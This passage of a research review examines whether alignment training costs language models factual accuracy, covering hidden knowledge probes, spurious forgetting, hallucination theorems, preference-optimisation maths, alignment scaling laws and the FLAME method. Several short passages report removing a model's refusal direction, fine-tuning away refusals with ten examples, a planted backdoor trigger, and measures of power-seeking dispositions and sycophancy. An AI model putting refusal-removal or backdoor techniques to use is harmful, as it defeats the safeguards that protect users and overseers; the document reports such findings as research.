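Alignment barely changed where the model stores simple facts, but it greatly changed what determines whether the model answers. Du and colleagues calculated each model's refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. The aligned Llama refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's cut it only to 95%.

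The statements were simple ones, about things like which country a city is in or the symbol of a chemical element, and the model only had to judge them. Recalling the birthplace of a minor actress is much harder. The results show where facts are represented in the model, but they give little evidence about how many obscure ones survive. Ulurmak and Kurban rightly treat the idea that safety training changes a model's behaviour without fully changing its representations as only a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

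### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

A harder test of hidden knowledge uses questions that models usually get wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, formed every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

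The score can come from a probe or from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. If the probe gives a higher average K than any output-based score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the model's true-or-false judgement did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. Yet Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

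The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge that a model has. The earlier experiment on PaLM 2 classed a fact as Unknown if the base model failed to produce it in 170 attempts, so the base model may have held some of the facts classed as Unknown.

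Hidden knowledge can still be hard to use. On average, the three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers generated 1,000 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the best, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the correct answer wherever the model hadn't generated it, but a developer would have to know the answer already to do this.

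Gekhman and colleagues don't show that alignment hid any of this knowledge. All three models were instruction-trained, and the main comparison includes no base models. The gap between recognising and producing an answer may already exist after pretraining. To attribute it to alignment, one would need to show that the gap is wider in an aligned model than in its base model on the same test.

### Facts that return after brief retraining

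The clearest evidence that a model can retain a fact even when it answers wrongly comes from an experiment with made-up facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on statements giving the birthdays, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. Because they had invented everyone, they knew exactly which facts the model had learned at each stage.

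Within the first 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the old facts, the researchers retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the researchers checked only the first token of each answer when they measured the fall, but required the whole answer to be right when they measured the recovery.

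Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They argue that the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task (the term doesn't refer specifically to making models helpful or safe). The changes in the weights give some support to this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing it. Later steps changed them in quite different directions, especially in the lower layers.

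The paper also gives a mathematical argument for how outputs can change while the old information survives. Treat a layer as a matrix *W* that turns inputs *X* into outputs *Y* = *WX*. Suppose training adds a change Δ*W* that is orthogonal to the existing weights, so that *W*ᵀΔ*W* = 0. The outputs then shift by Δ*Y* = Δ*WX*, and

*Y*ᵀΔ*Y* = *X*ᵀ*W*ᵀΔ*WX* = 0

The shift is at right angles to the old outputs, so it adds a new component without cancelling the old one. Later layers may still respond differently to the combination. The full proof covers a stack of linear layers, but real language models are not linear. Zheng and colleagues also expect the orthogonality condition to hold only in the lower layers.

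"Task alignment" may not be the best description of what the model lost. The old and new tasks both consisted of questions about people, so the model hadn't forgotten how to answer such questions. Retraining on half of the people in the old task restored the facts about the other half, so most of the damage must have been common to all of them. This would fit the interference account of Kaplan and colleagues if training on the new names shifted the answers for all the old names in a similar direction, because a little retraining could then reverse the shift for all of them at once.

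*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that task alignment usually extends over only the first few tokens of an answer, making it easy to disrupt and restore. The paper recommends training that maintains alignment over roughly 10 to 20 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues also found the pattern in safety training. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples eliminated its resistance to harmful requests, and brief training on ten refusals restored it almost completely. This shows that a behaviour can return quickly, but it is weak evidence about factual knowledge.

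Facts could be easier or harder to recover after ordinary alignment than in the invented-people experiment. The researchers trained their model on the old facts for a long time, until it answered almost every question about them correctly. An obscure fact may appear only a few times in a base model's pretraining data, so the model's memory of it could be more fragile. But much alignment data teaches style and format, which may disturb stored facts less than training on thousands of new biographies does.

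### Signs of real loss

Even in the invented-people experiment, about 4% of the old answers did not return. The losses seem to have come in two phases. After the abrupt change in the first 150 steps, the model's error on the old questions fell slightly and then rose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the later rise came from learning the new people's facts. If they are right, fine-tuning first misdirects the model's answers, which can be quickly reversed, and then slowly erases some of the underlying knowledge.

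The late loss of familiar facts in the PaLM 2 experiment fits the slower kind of damage. But that experiment only counted wrong answers, and *Inside-Out* treats whether the model had fully forgotten those facts as an open question. A retraining test like Zheng's would help answer that question.

The concern that fine-tuning erases knowledge goes back at least to *LoRAMoE* (2023), which described a conflict between improving a model with more SFT data and preserving its world knowledge. It proposed adding several small trainable modules to the model, with a router to combine them. The experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, and models and training recipes have changed a great deal since. Without a probe or a recovery test, a lower score on factual questions would also be consistent with either erased or unexpressed knowledge.

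Whether training erases knowledge probably depends more on its length and content than on whether it counts as "alignment". A short run that teaches a new style of answer may leave most facts recoverable, while a long run that makes the model memorise unfamiliar facts is more likely to destroy some. Developers would need to prevent that loss during training. Aligning a model by prompting alone can't erase anything, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

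### Losing the signs of uncertainty

A model can keep all its facts and still become less reliable to use if alignment removes the signs that distinguish its well-founded answers from its guesses. Users and automatic checks then have more trouble finding the errors, even if recall stays the same.

By 2023, studies had identified part of this problem. Aligned models tended to be overconfident and less well calibrated than base models. Du and colleagues cite those studies and OpenAI's GPT-4 report from the same year, which discussed the change in confidence. They looked for a cause in *entropy neurons*, units in the last layer that change a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. The base and aligned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the cause lies elsewhere and remains unknown.

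Resampling offers another way to estimate confidence. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same, and calculates

U = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers split evenly between two groups, U is about 0.69. If all ten fall into one group, U is zero.

This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose it gives ten identical correct answers to one question and ten identical wrong answers to another. U is zero for both, so the evaluator can't use it to find the error, and more samples don't help if the model keeps giving the same answers.

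Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this happens. The preprint, by a single independent researcher, uses "alignment tax" to mean the loss of this uncertainty signal rather than lower accuracy. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from models at different stages of training:

| Starting model | Stage | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
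|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fully aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The change in Qwen is large. Liu attributes such collapses to DPO rather than SFT, but the evidence is weak. Qwen's developers have not released an SFT-only version, so nobody can separate the effects of the two stages in that model. In the Zephyr chain, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is only five more questions out of 200, and SFT and DPO each reduced the average number of groups by about 0.6.

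The groups also reflect wording more than meaning. Liu put two answers together if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, and by this method the aligned Qwen's answers formed a single group on 28.5% of questions. When Liu instead used models that judge whether two answers imply each other, the figure fell to between 6% and 9% of the same questions. Comparing numerical representations of the answers' meanings gave 79% on a larger set of 790 questions. The aligned Mistral-7B-Instruct looks almost as varied as a base model by wording, with a single group on 1% of 200 questions, but by numerical representations it had a single group on 78% of a 50-question subset. A ranking of models by wording may therefore partly measure how freely they rephrase the same answer.

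Answer length also affects the grouping. On 50 questions, the share whose answers formed a single group fell from 32% to 8% when Liu allowed Qwen 200 tokens per answer instead of 40. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, so some of this drop comes from the method of grouping.

Resampling may not have worked well before alignment either. The base models' answers fell into nine or more groups on average. If nearly every question produces nine or ten groups, U is high for correct and incorrect answers alike, and again it can't separate them. For U to separate them, answers would need to be consistent on questions the model can answer correctly and varied on the rest.

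The effect on error detection is easier to see within an aligned model. Liu measured error detection with AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, where chance is 0.5. On questions with a single group, resampling necessarily scored 0.5. *Token entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens within one answer, scored 0.603. This signal is weak, but it requires only one answer, and some of it remains after alignment. In the Zephyr chain, average token entropy fell by about a third from the base model to the model after DPO.

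The differences between recipes suggest that preference optimisation doesn't have to make answers uniform. The final Tulu 3 model's average number of groups was statistically indistinguishable from its base model's, so at least by this measure of wording, one fully aligned model kept almost all of its variety. We can't tell which part of the recipe preserved it, because Tulu 3 and Zephyr differ in their starting models and preference data as well as in the use of RLVR. Developers who rely on resampling therefore need to test it on the model they use and check that the answers vary more when the model is wrong.

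## Does any proof show that the cost is unavoidable?

None of the best-known proofs shows that alignment must make a model less factual. Three theorems establish that certain models must hallucinate, but none compares a base model with its aligned version. The factuality cost is the difference between those two models' scores, so a limit on one score can't establish it. A better argument that the cost is unavoidable starts from the fact that one set of weights has to serve several goals. So far, the mathematics shows under what conditions those goals would conflict, but not that real models meet those conditions.

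### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a pretrained model can have a high hallucination rate even if its training text contains no errors. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as who ate what for lunch and where. It uses a special sense of calibration, in which the statements a model produces with a given frequency have, on average, that same frequency in real text.

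A model that only repeated facts from its training data would produce them too often, because some of the facts in any new text will be new. To match real text, the model has to reserve some probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false. Kalai and Vempala estimate the share of new facts with a method associated with Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which counts how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

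hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

Suppose M is 20%, there are a million documents, and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The last term is then 0.7 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. If the model's miscalibration is 0.2, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem no longer implies that the model hallucinates.

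The simplest version of the theorem assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, and it gives little reason to expect a model to invent academic references, since most real ones appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala also count an empty statement as true, so a model that outputs only empty statements never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because real documents state facts. They write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

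### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may decline to do so. They compare generating an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. The test for this task contains valid answers and random wrong ones in equal numbers. Any language model can take it by accepting each answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that often misjudges answers in this way must also generate errors:

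error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The ratio compares the largest number of valid answers to any question with the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it would accept and the share of the training distribution that those answers make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever it is large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss.

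For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, and both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid. If *s* is the share of the N training examples whose question receives a substantive answer only once, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If *s* is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models err at a rate of about *s*, so this lower bound can't be raised much.

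A model that declines to answer can avoid these errors. Suppose 95% of the training examples give a date and 5% decline. A model that always declines makes no errors and has a δ of 0.95, so the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful exception, a system that answers the questions its database and calculator cover and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

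These two theorems therefore limit the score before alignment but allow it to improve afterwards. Alignment can push a model's hallucination rate below the limit by making the model less calibrated. But poor calibration doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, because the inequalities set a minimum hallucination rate but no maximum. A badly calibrated model may hallucinate far more than its base model did, and the overconfidence found in aligned models may be an example of this.

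Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after alignment to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know", which rewards guessing, so they propose changing the scoring. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not prove that an aligned model must be less accurate than its base model.

### Errors in every computable model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a much more general result that covers every language model a computer can run. It defines truth as a function *f* that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output for some input differs from the one *f* assigns.

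The proof uses *diagonalisation*, a method that Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. All the models can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for every stage of each model's training, and all the possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. *f* is then chosen so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and more training can't change this, because the further-trained model is also on the list. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

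This construction chooses the truth after fixing the models. It proves that no model could be right under every possible truth, which is a sensible limit on a general problem solver. But the birthplace of a minor actress doesn't depend on what any model says about it, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must get such facts wrong. Even if a model must err on infinitely many questions, the chance of anyone asking one of them can be tiny. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility and argues that the errors can still be made rare.

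Under this definition, each question has only one correct output, so "I don't know" is an error unless it happens to be that output. This is why Xu and colleagues can call hallucination inevitable even though the system with the database and calculator never hallucinates by Kalai's definition. The list includes both base and aligned models, and the theorem doesn't show which of them err more often.

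### What preference optimisation would do in the ideal case

Since these general theorems don't establish a cost, the next place to look is the goal of alignment training itself. RLHF and DPO usually aim for a high reward while limiting how far the model moves from a reference model. For a question *x*, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Training tries to maximise

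J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how heavily it counts.

To find the best π, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into J gives

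J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So the ideal result of training is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose β is 1 and the base model, which serves as the reference, gives a short true answer with probability 0.6 and a detailed false one with probability 0.4.

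| What the reward favours | Reward for the true answer | Reward for the false answer | Probability of the true answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Detail and truth equally | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

In the first row, for instance, the true answer keeps its weight of 0.6 while the false one's grows to 0.4 × 2.718, or about 1.09. The total weight is then 1.69, so the true answer's probability falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.69, or 0.36. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. The reward for detail cuts the true answer's probability to 0.17 when β is 0.5, but only to 0.48 when β is 2.

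The cost in this example comes entirely from the reward. With more than two possible answers, the total probability of the true ones falls if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is lower over the reference model's true answers than over its false ones. DPO also raised or lowered the FActScore in the *FLAME* pilot depending on which answers the team marked as preferred.

The formula also applies to each question separately. If a safety reward distinguishes only between answers to harmful requests, the best model refuses those requests far more often and answers factual questions exactly as before. A proof that the cost is unavoidable therefore cannot rely on the training goal alone and would have to use some limitation of real models or of real training.

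The ideal case assumes that the reference model is already a reasonable source. Developers usually use the model after SFT as the reference, so π_ref already lacks any accuracy lost during SFT. Preference optimisation also can't easily restore a fact that the reference model almost never outputs. With β at 1, a reward of 1 raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to only 0.0027.

### What the ideal case leaves out

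Real models have a limited number of weights, so they can't adjust their answers to each question independently. Training also covers only a small sample of questions, and what the model learns from them spreads to others. This can happen, for example, through the interference between similar subjects that Kaplan and colleagues described. Safety training on questions about poisons could make a model vaguer about ordinary chemistry, even though the reward didn't favor vague answers there.

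Optimisation is also imperfect, so DPO and RLHF may stop in different places even when they start from the same reference model and preferences and therefore have the same ideal solution. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-optimisation methods on three model architectures. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF, largely preserved the geometry of the base model's internal representations, whereas DPO often distorted it, though the effects depended partly on the architecture. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect parts of the model that the ideal formula doesn't describe. However, the study measured how models represent preferences, so it doesn't show that DPO reduces factuality more than PPO does.

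### Several goals in one set of weights

The strongest argument that the cost is unavoidable starts from these limitations. An assistant has to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and recall facts with the same weights. If the base model's weights were already the best possible for recall, changing them could not improve recall. But pretraining teaches the model to predict text, including false statements, so the base weights are unlikely to be the best for giving correct answers. A proof would have to show that these goals require conflicting changes to the weights.

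Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turned this into geometry. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. Alignment shifts the activations by a vector δ whose length can't exceed a budget B, which comes from the KL penalty. If *v* is the safety direction and *c* is a capability direction, both of length 1, then

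safety gain = ⟨*v*, δ⟩ and capability change = ⟨*c*, δ⟩

The *tax rate* τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction *v* that lies within the space of capability directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). If *v* is at right angles to all the capability directions, τ is 0 and the whole budget B can go towards safety without changing any capability. If *v* lies entirely within the capability space, τ is 1 and any safety gain changes some capability.

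A change in capability isn't always a loss, however. The tax rate squares the overlap, so it comes out the same whether safety and capability agree or conflict. Young's own formulas give the following for a single capability:

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate τ | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest possible safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
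| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

At 0°, safety and capability rise together, although Young calls the trade-off there "linear and unavoidable". Increasing safety reduces capability only when the angle is more than 90°. Even at 120°, a developer can reach 87% of the maximum safety gain without losing capability, and only the rest reduces it. Whether the cost is unavoidable therefore depends on both the angle and how much safety the developer demands.

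Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. Some overlap reflects real connections in the data and remains however large the model becomes. The rest arises because the model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If *m* unrelated capabilities have random directions in *d* dimensions, this second part averages *m*/*d*. For 100 capabilities, that is about 2.4% in 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in 8,192. However, if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, this part does not shrink as models get larger.

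This theory fits factual knowledge poorly. A model can recall far more facts than it has dimensions. If each fact counted as a separate capability with its own direction, those directions would generally span the whole space, and any safety gain would change at least one of these capabilities. Even this strongest form of the argument from limited capacity doesn't show that the model would get facts wrong, because after a small shift it still gives the right answer as long as that answer scores higher than the others. The theory also uses a single δ for every input, whereas a real model can shift its activations on harmful requests and barely change them on factual questions.

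Young doesn't present earlier experiments as evidence for the theory, because any account that ranges smoothly from full conflict to independence would fit them. The theory does make a testable prediction that the tax on a task falls as models get wider if the task's overlap with safety is accidental, and levels off if the overlap is real.

Adding goals can create new conflicts. If two safety goals are at right angles to each other and each has an overlap of −0.5 with the same capability, keeping that capability fixed lowers the effective correlation between the goals from 0 to −0.33, so progress on one tends to set back the other. If one goal instead helps the capability and the other harms it, the correlation rises to +0.33. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far aligning a model with one value forces coordinated changes in the rest, and it allows for models in which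 the values move almost independently. It measures values rather than facts, but it also treats competition between goals as a matter of degree.

Other proofs apply to different losses or reach the opposite conclusion. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when the geometry of training meets certain conditions, but its theorem covers safety lost during later fine-tuning, not factuality lost during alignment. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, claim to prove that a model can become safer and keep its core capabilities if training projects its updates away from the directions those capabilities use. Both results depend on their assumptions, and together they suggest that geometry alone doesn't determine whether the cost is unavoidable.

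People's goals for AI can compete too. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to work on reducing hallucinations because it makes models more competent. This is a disagreement about what to build, and it wouldn't prevent a developer who wanted both safety and accuracy from getting them.

### Measuring the cost at a fixed level of safety

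Measurements could show whether competition between goals becomes more or less of a problem as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the *alignment burden* as the effort or cost of bringing a model to a fixed safety target, and models it as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the model's size and α differs from one risk to another. Canale offers three ways to measure the burden: the number of failures that testers find, the training effort needed to reach the target, and the capability lost on the way there. The last of these is the alignment tax at a fixed safety level.

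Canale's experiments measure only training effort. If α is below 1, the computing power needed grows more slowly than the model. For three of the risks, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method at every size and fixing the targets and decision rules in advance. A separate analysis, also preregistered, used published data on small Pythia models trained to classify text under attack.

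| Risk | Safety target | α for computing power (interval) | Growth compared with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | at most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | slower |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | at most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | slower |
| Sycophancy | at most 55% agreement with the user | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |
| Attacks on the Pythia classifiers | at most 10% succeed | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | slower |

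An α of 0.48 means that doubling a model's size raises the computing power needed by about 39%. For truthfulness, the computing power needed barely changes with model size. A larger model uses more computing power for each training example but needs fewer examples.

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model had little to correct. Before any corrective training, the rate of false answers already fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its own starting rate, α was 0.57, with an interval too wide to support a conclusion. A replication on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters supported the same conclusions about truthfulness and dispositions, although the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model.

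Canale also tested a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model print a hostile phrase. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. When the training didn't include it, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. How much training a model needs therefore depends heavily on whether the developer knows what to correct.

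In one set of models, training on either truthfulness or dispositions improved the other, so the two goals did not compete. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Part of the benefit may come from practice with the format, since all the tests asked the model to choose between two answers.

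The cost is unavoidable in the paper's mathematical model, but only because Canale assumes that every correction permanently uses up some of the language model's capability. If the burden of any corrected risk also grows faster than the language model, a language model growing at a constant rate eventually has no capability left. Canale notes that in real training one correction can fix a whole family of failures, that the lost capability is partly recoverable, and that the experiments didn't test whether costs accumulate this way.

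The experiments do offer slight evidence that alignment reduces capability in small models. A run counted as a success only if the model's MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost capability during training, so it met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. For larger models, passing this check is little evidence that recall was preserved. The Llama model that Sun and colleagues trained for safety would have passed, despite losing most of its SimpleQA score.

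## Can better training data and rewards keep answers factual?

Better data and rewards can recover much of the factuality lost in alignment, and several methods seem to do so without making answers less helpful or less detailed. It is unclear whether they can recover all of it, because most of the studies start from an already aligned model and so don't show how accurate the pretrained model was.

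In an early attempt in 2023, Tian and colleagues ranked a model's own answers by factual accuracy and used the ranking as preference pairs for DPO. Lin and colleagues object that this work optimised accuracy alone and overlooked the effect on instruction following. Two more methods aimed at factuality, FactAlign and self-alignment with knowledge feedback, followed in 2024. *FLAME*, from the same year, presents a method intended to keep a model factual while aligning it for general use.

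### FLAME's recipe

FLAME changes the training only for requests that need accurate facts, such as one for a brief history of coffee, and not for requests such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

Lin and colleagues began with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human answers. They first fine-tuned the model in the standard way and used the fine-tuned model to classify each instruction as fact-based or not. For the SFT stage, they kept the human answers to instructions that were not fact-based. For each fact-based instruction, they instead used ten answers sampled from the base model, which they prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. These examples show the model what a good answer looks like, but most of the facts have to come from its own weights.

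For the DPO stage, the team built preference pairs as in standard alignment, by having the fine-tuned model rate its own answers for instruction following. For fact-based instructions, the team added pairs chosen by a fact checker that, much like FActScore, compares each claim with retrieved documents. In each of these pairs, the preferred answer had the highest share of correct claims and the rejected answer had the lowest. The team discarded pairs whose instruction-following ratings differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale, so that the model wouldn't learn to be accurate by being unhelpful.

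These are the results on 183 biographies, with facts counted per answer:

| Version of Llama-2 70B | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own aligned version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
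| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Standard alignment lowered the score by 10.8 points, and FLAME recovered 5.6 of them, about half. FLAME is still less precise than the base model, but it states about ten more correct facts per biography, along with 15 more false ones. Compared with standard alignment, it states more correct facts and fewer false ones. The same holds on the factual AlpacaEval prompts, where its FActScore is 7.1 points higher, and on FAVA, where it is 6.0 points higher. Lin and colleagues give no base-model scores for those two tests.

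FLAME followed instructions about as well as the standard aligned model, with GPT-4 preferring FLAME's answers in 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. However, GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-Chat to the same standard model in 66.2% of comparisons, and Llama-2-Chat also stated the most false facts. FLAME may therefore avoid part of the loss of factuality only at a moderate level of helpfulness. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off would return in larger-scale alignment. Their method also includes no safety training, so their results don't show whether developers can teach models to refuse requests without making them less accurate.

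### What FLAME's gain depends on

Both stages contributed to the gain. The model scored 46.3 on biographies with the new SFT data and ordinary DPO, and 44.9 with ordinary SFT and the extra factuality pairs. The ordinary pairs were necessary too. When Lin and colleagues trained the standard SFT model on only the factuality pairs, its FActScore reached 47.1, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the standard aligned model only 40.8% of the time.

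Applying the factuality pairs to every instruction, including the creative ones, similarly raised the biography score slightly, from 45.0 to 46.8, but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. So the classifier mainly preserves helpfulness at this stage.

Lin and colleagues tried to make fact checking more precise by scoring only sentences that contain facts, since an opening such as "Of course" needs no check. The FActScore fell from 45.0 to 42.9, close to the 42.3 of standard alignment. They suspect that the sentence classifier made too many mistakes. If they are right, a moderately noisy reward can remove most of the benefit.

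Adding factuality pairs after standard SFT made answers on the three factual tests about 4% to 8% shorter than with ordinary DPO, but did not change the length of AlpacaEval answers. Some of this shortening is desirable. For example, the standard aligned model wrote a detailed biography full of errors when asked about Marianne McAndrew, an obscure name, while FLAME gave a short answer.

Training on the base model's own answers may not help every model, since Becker and colleagues saw no improvement with a small Qwen model. A 70-billion-parameter model probably makes fewer mistakes for training to reinforce, but the two studies also differ in their data and in how they measure accuracy.

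### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding short answers

FLAME collects its preference pairs before DPO begins, whereas in *online* reinforcement learning the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward function scores them. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less so.

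Like FActScore, a reward for precision alone can favour short, safe answers, and even a reward for the number of correct facts doesn't ensure that those facts are relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment at Meta in which researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

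Their solution combines three terms:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a checker finds supported. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

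The weight λ determines how far added detail can offset false claims in the reward. Suppose one answer makes five claims, all correct, and another makes 40, of which 30 are correct and ten are false. Leaving out the third term, the short answer scores higher when λ is 0.05, by 0.92 to 0.90, but the long answer scores higher when λ is 0.1, by 1.08 to 1.01. No setting is neutral, because the right balance depends on how much a false claim harms the reader.

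The Meta team applied this reward to *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On six sets of questions requiring long answers, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than those of comparable non-reasoning models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect this is because the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models focuses on mathematics and code.

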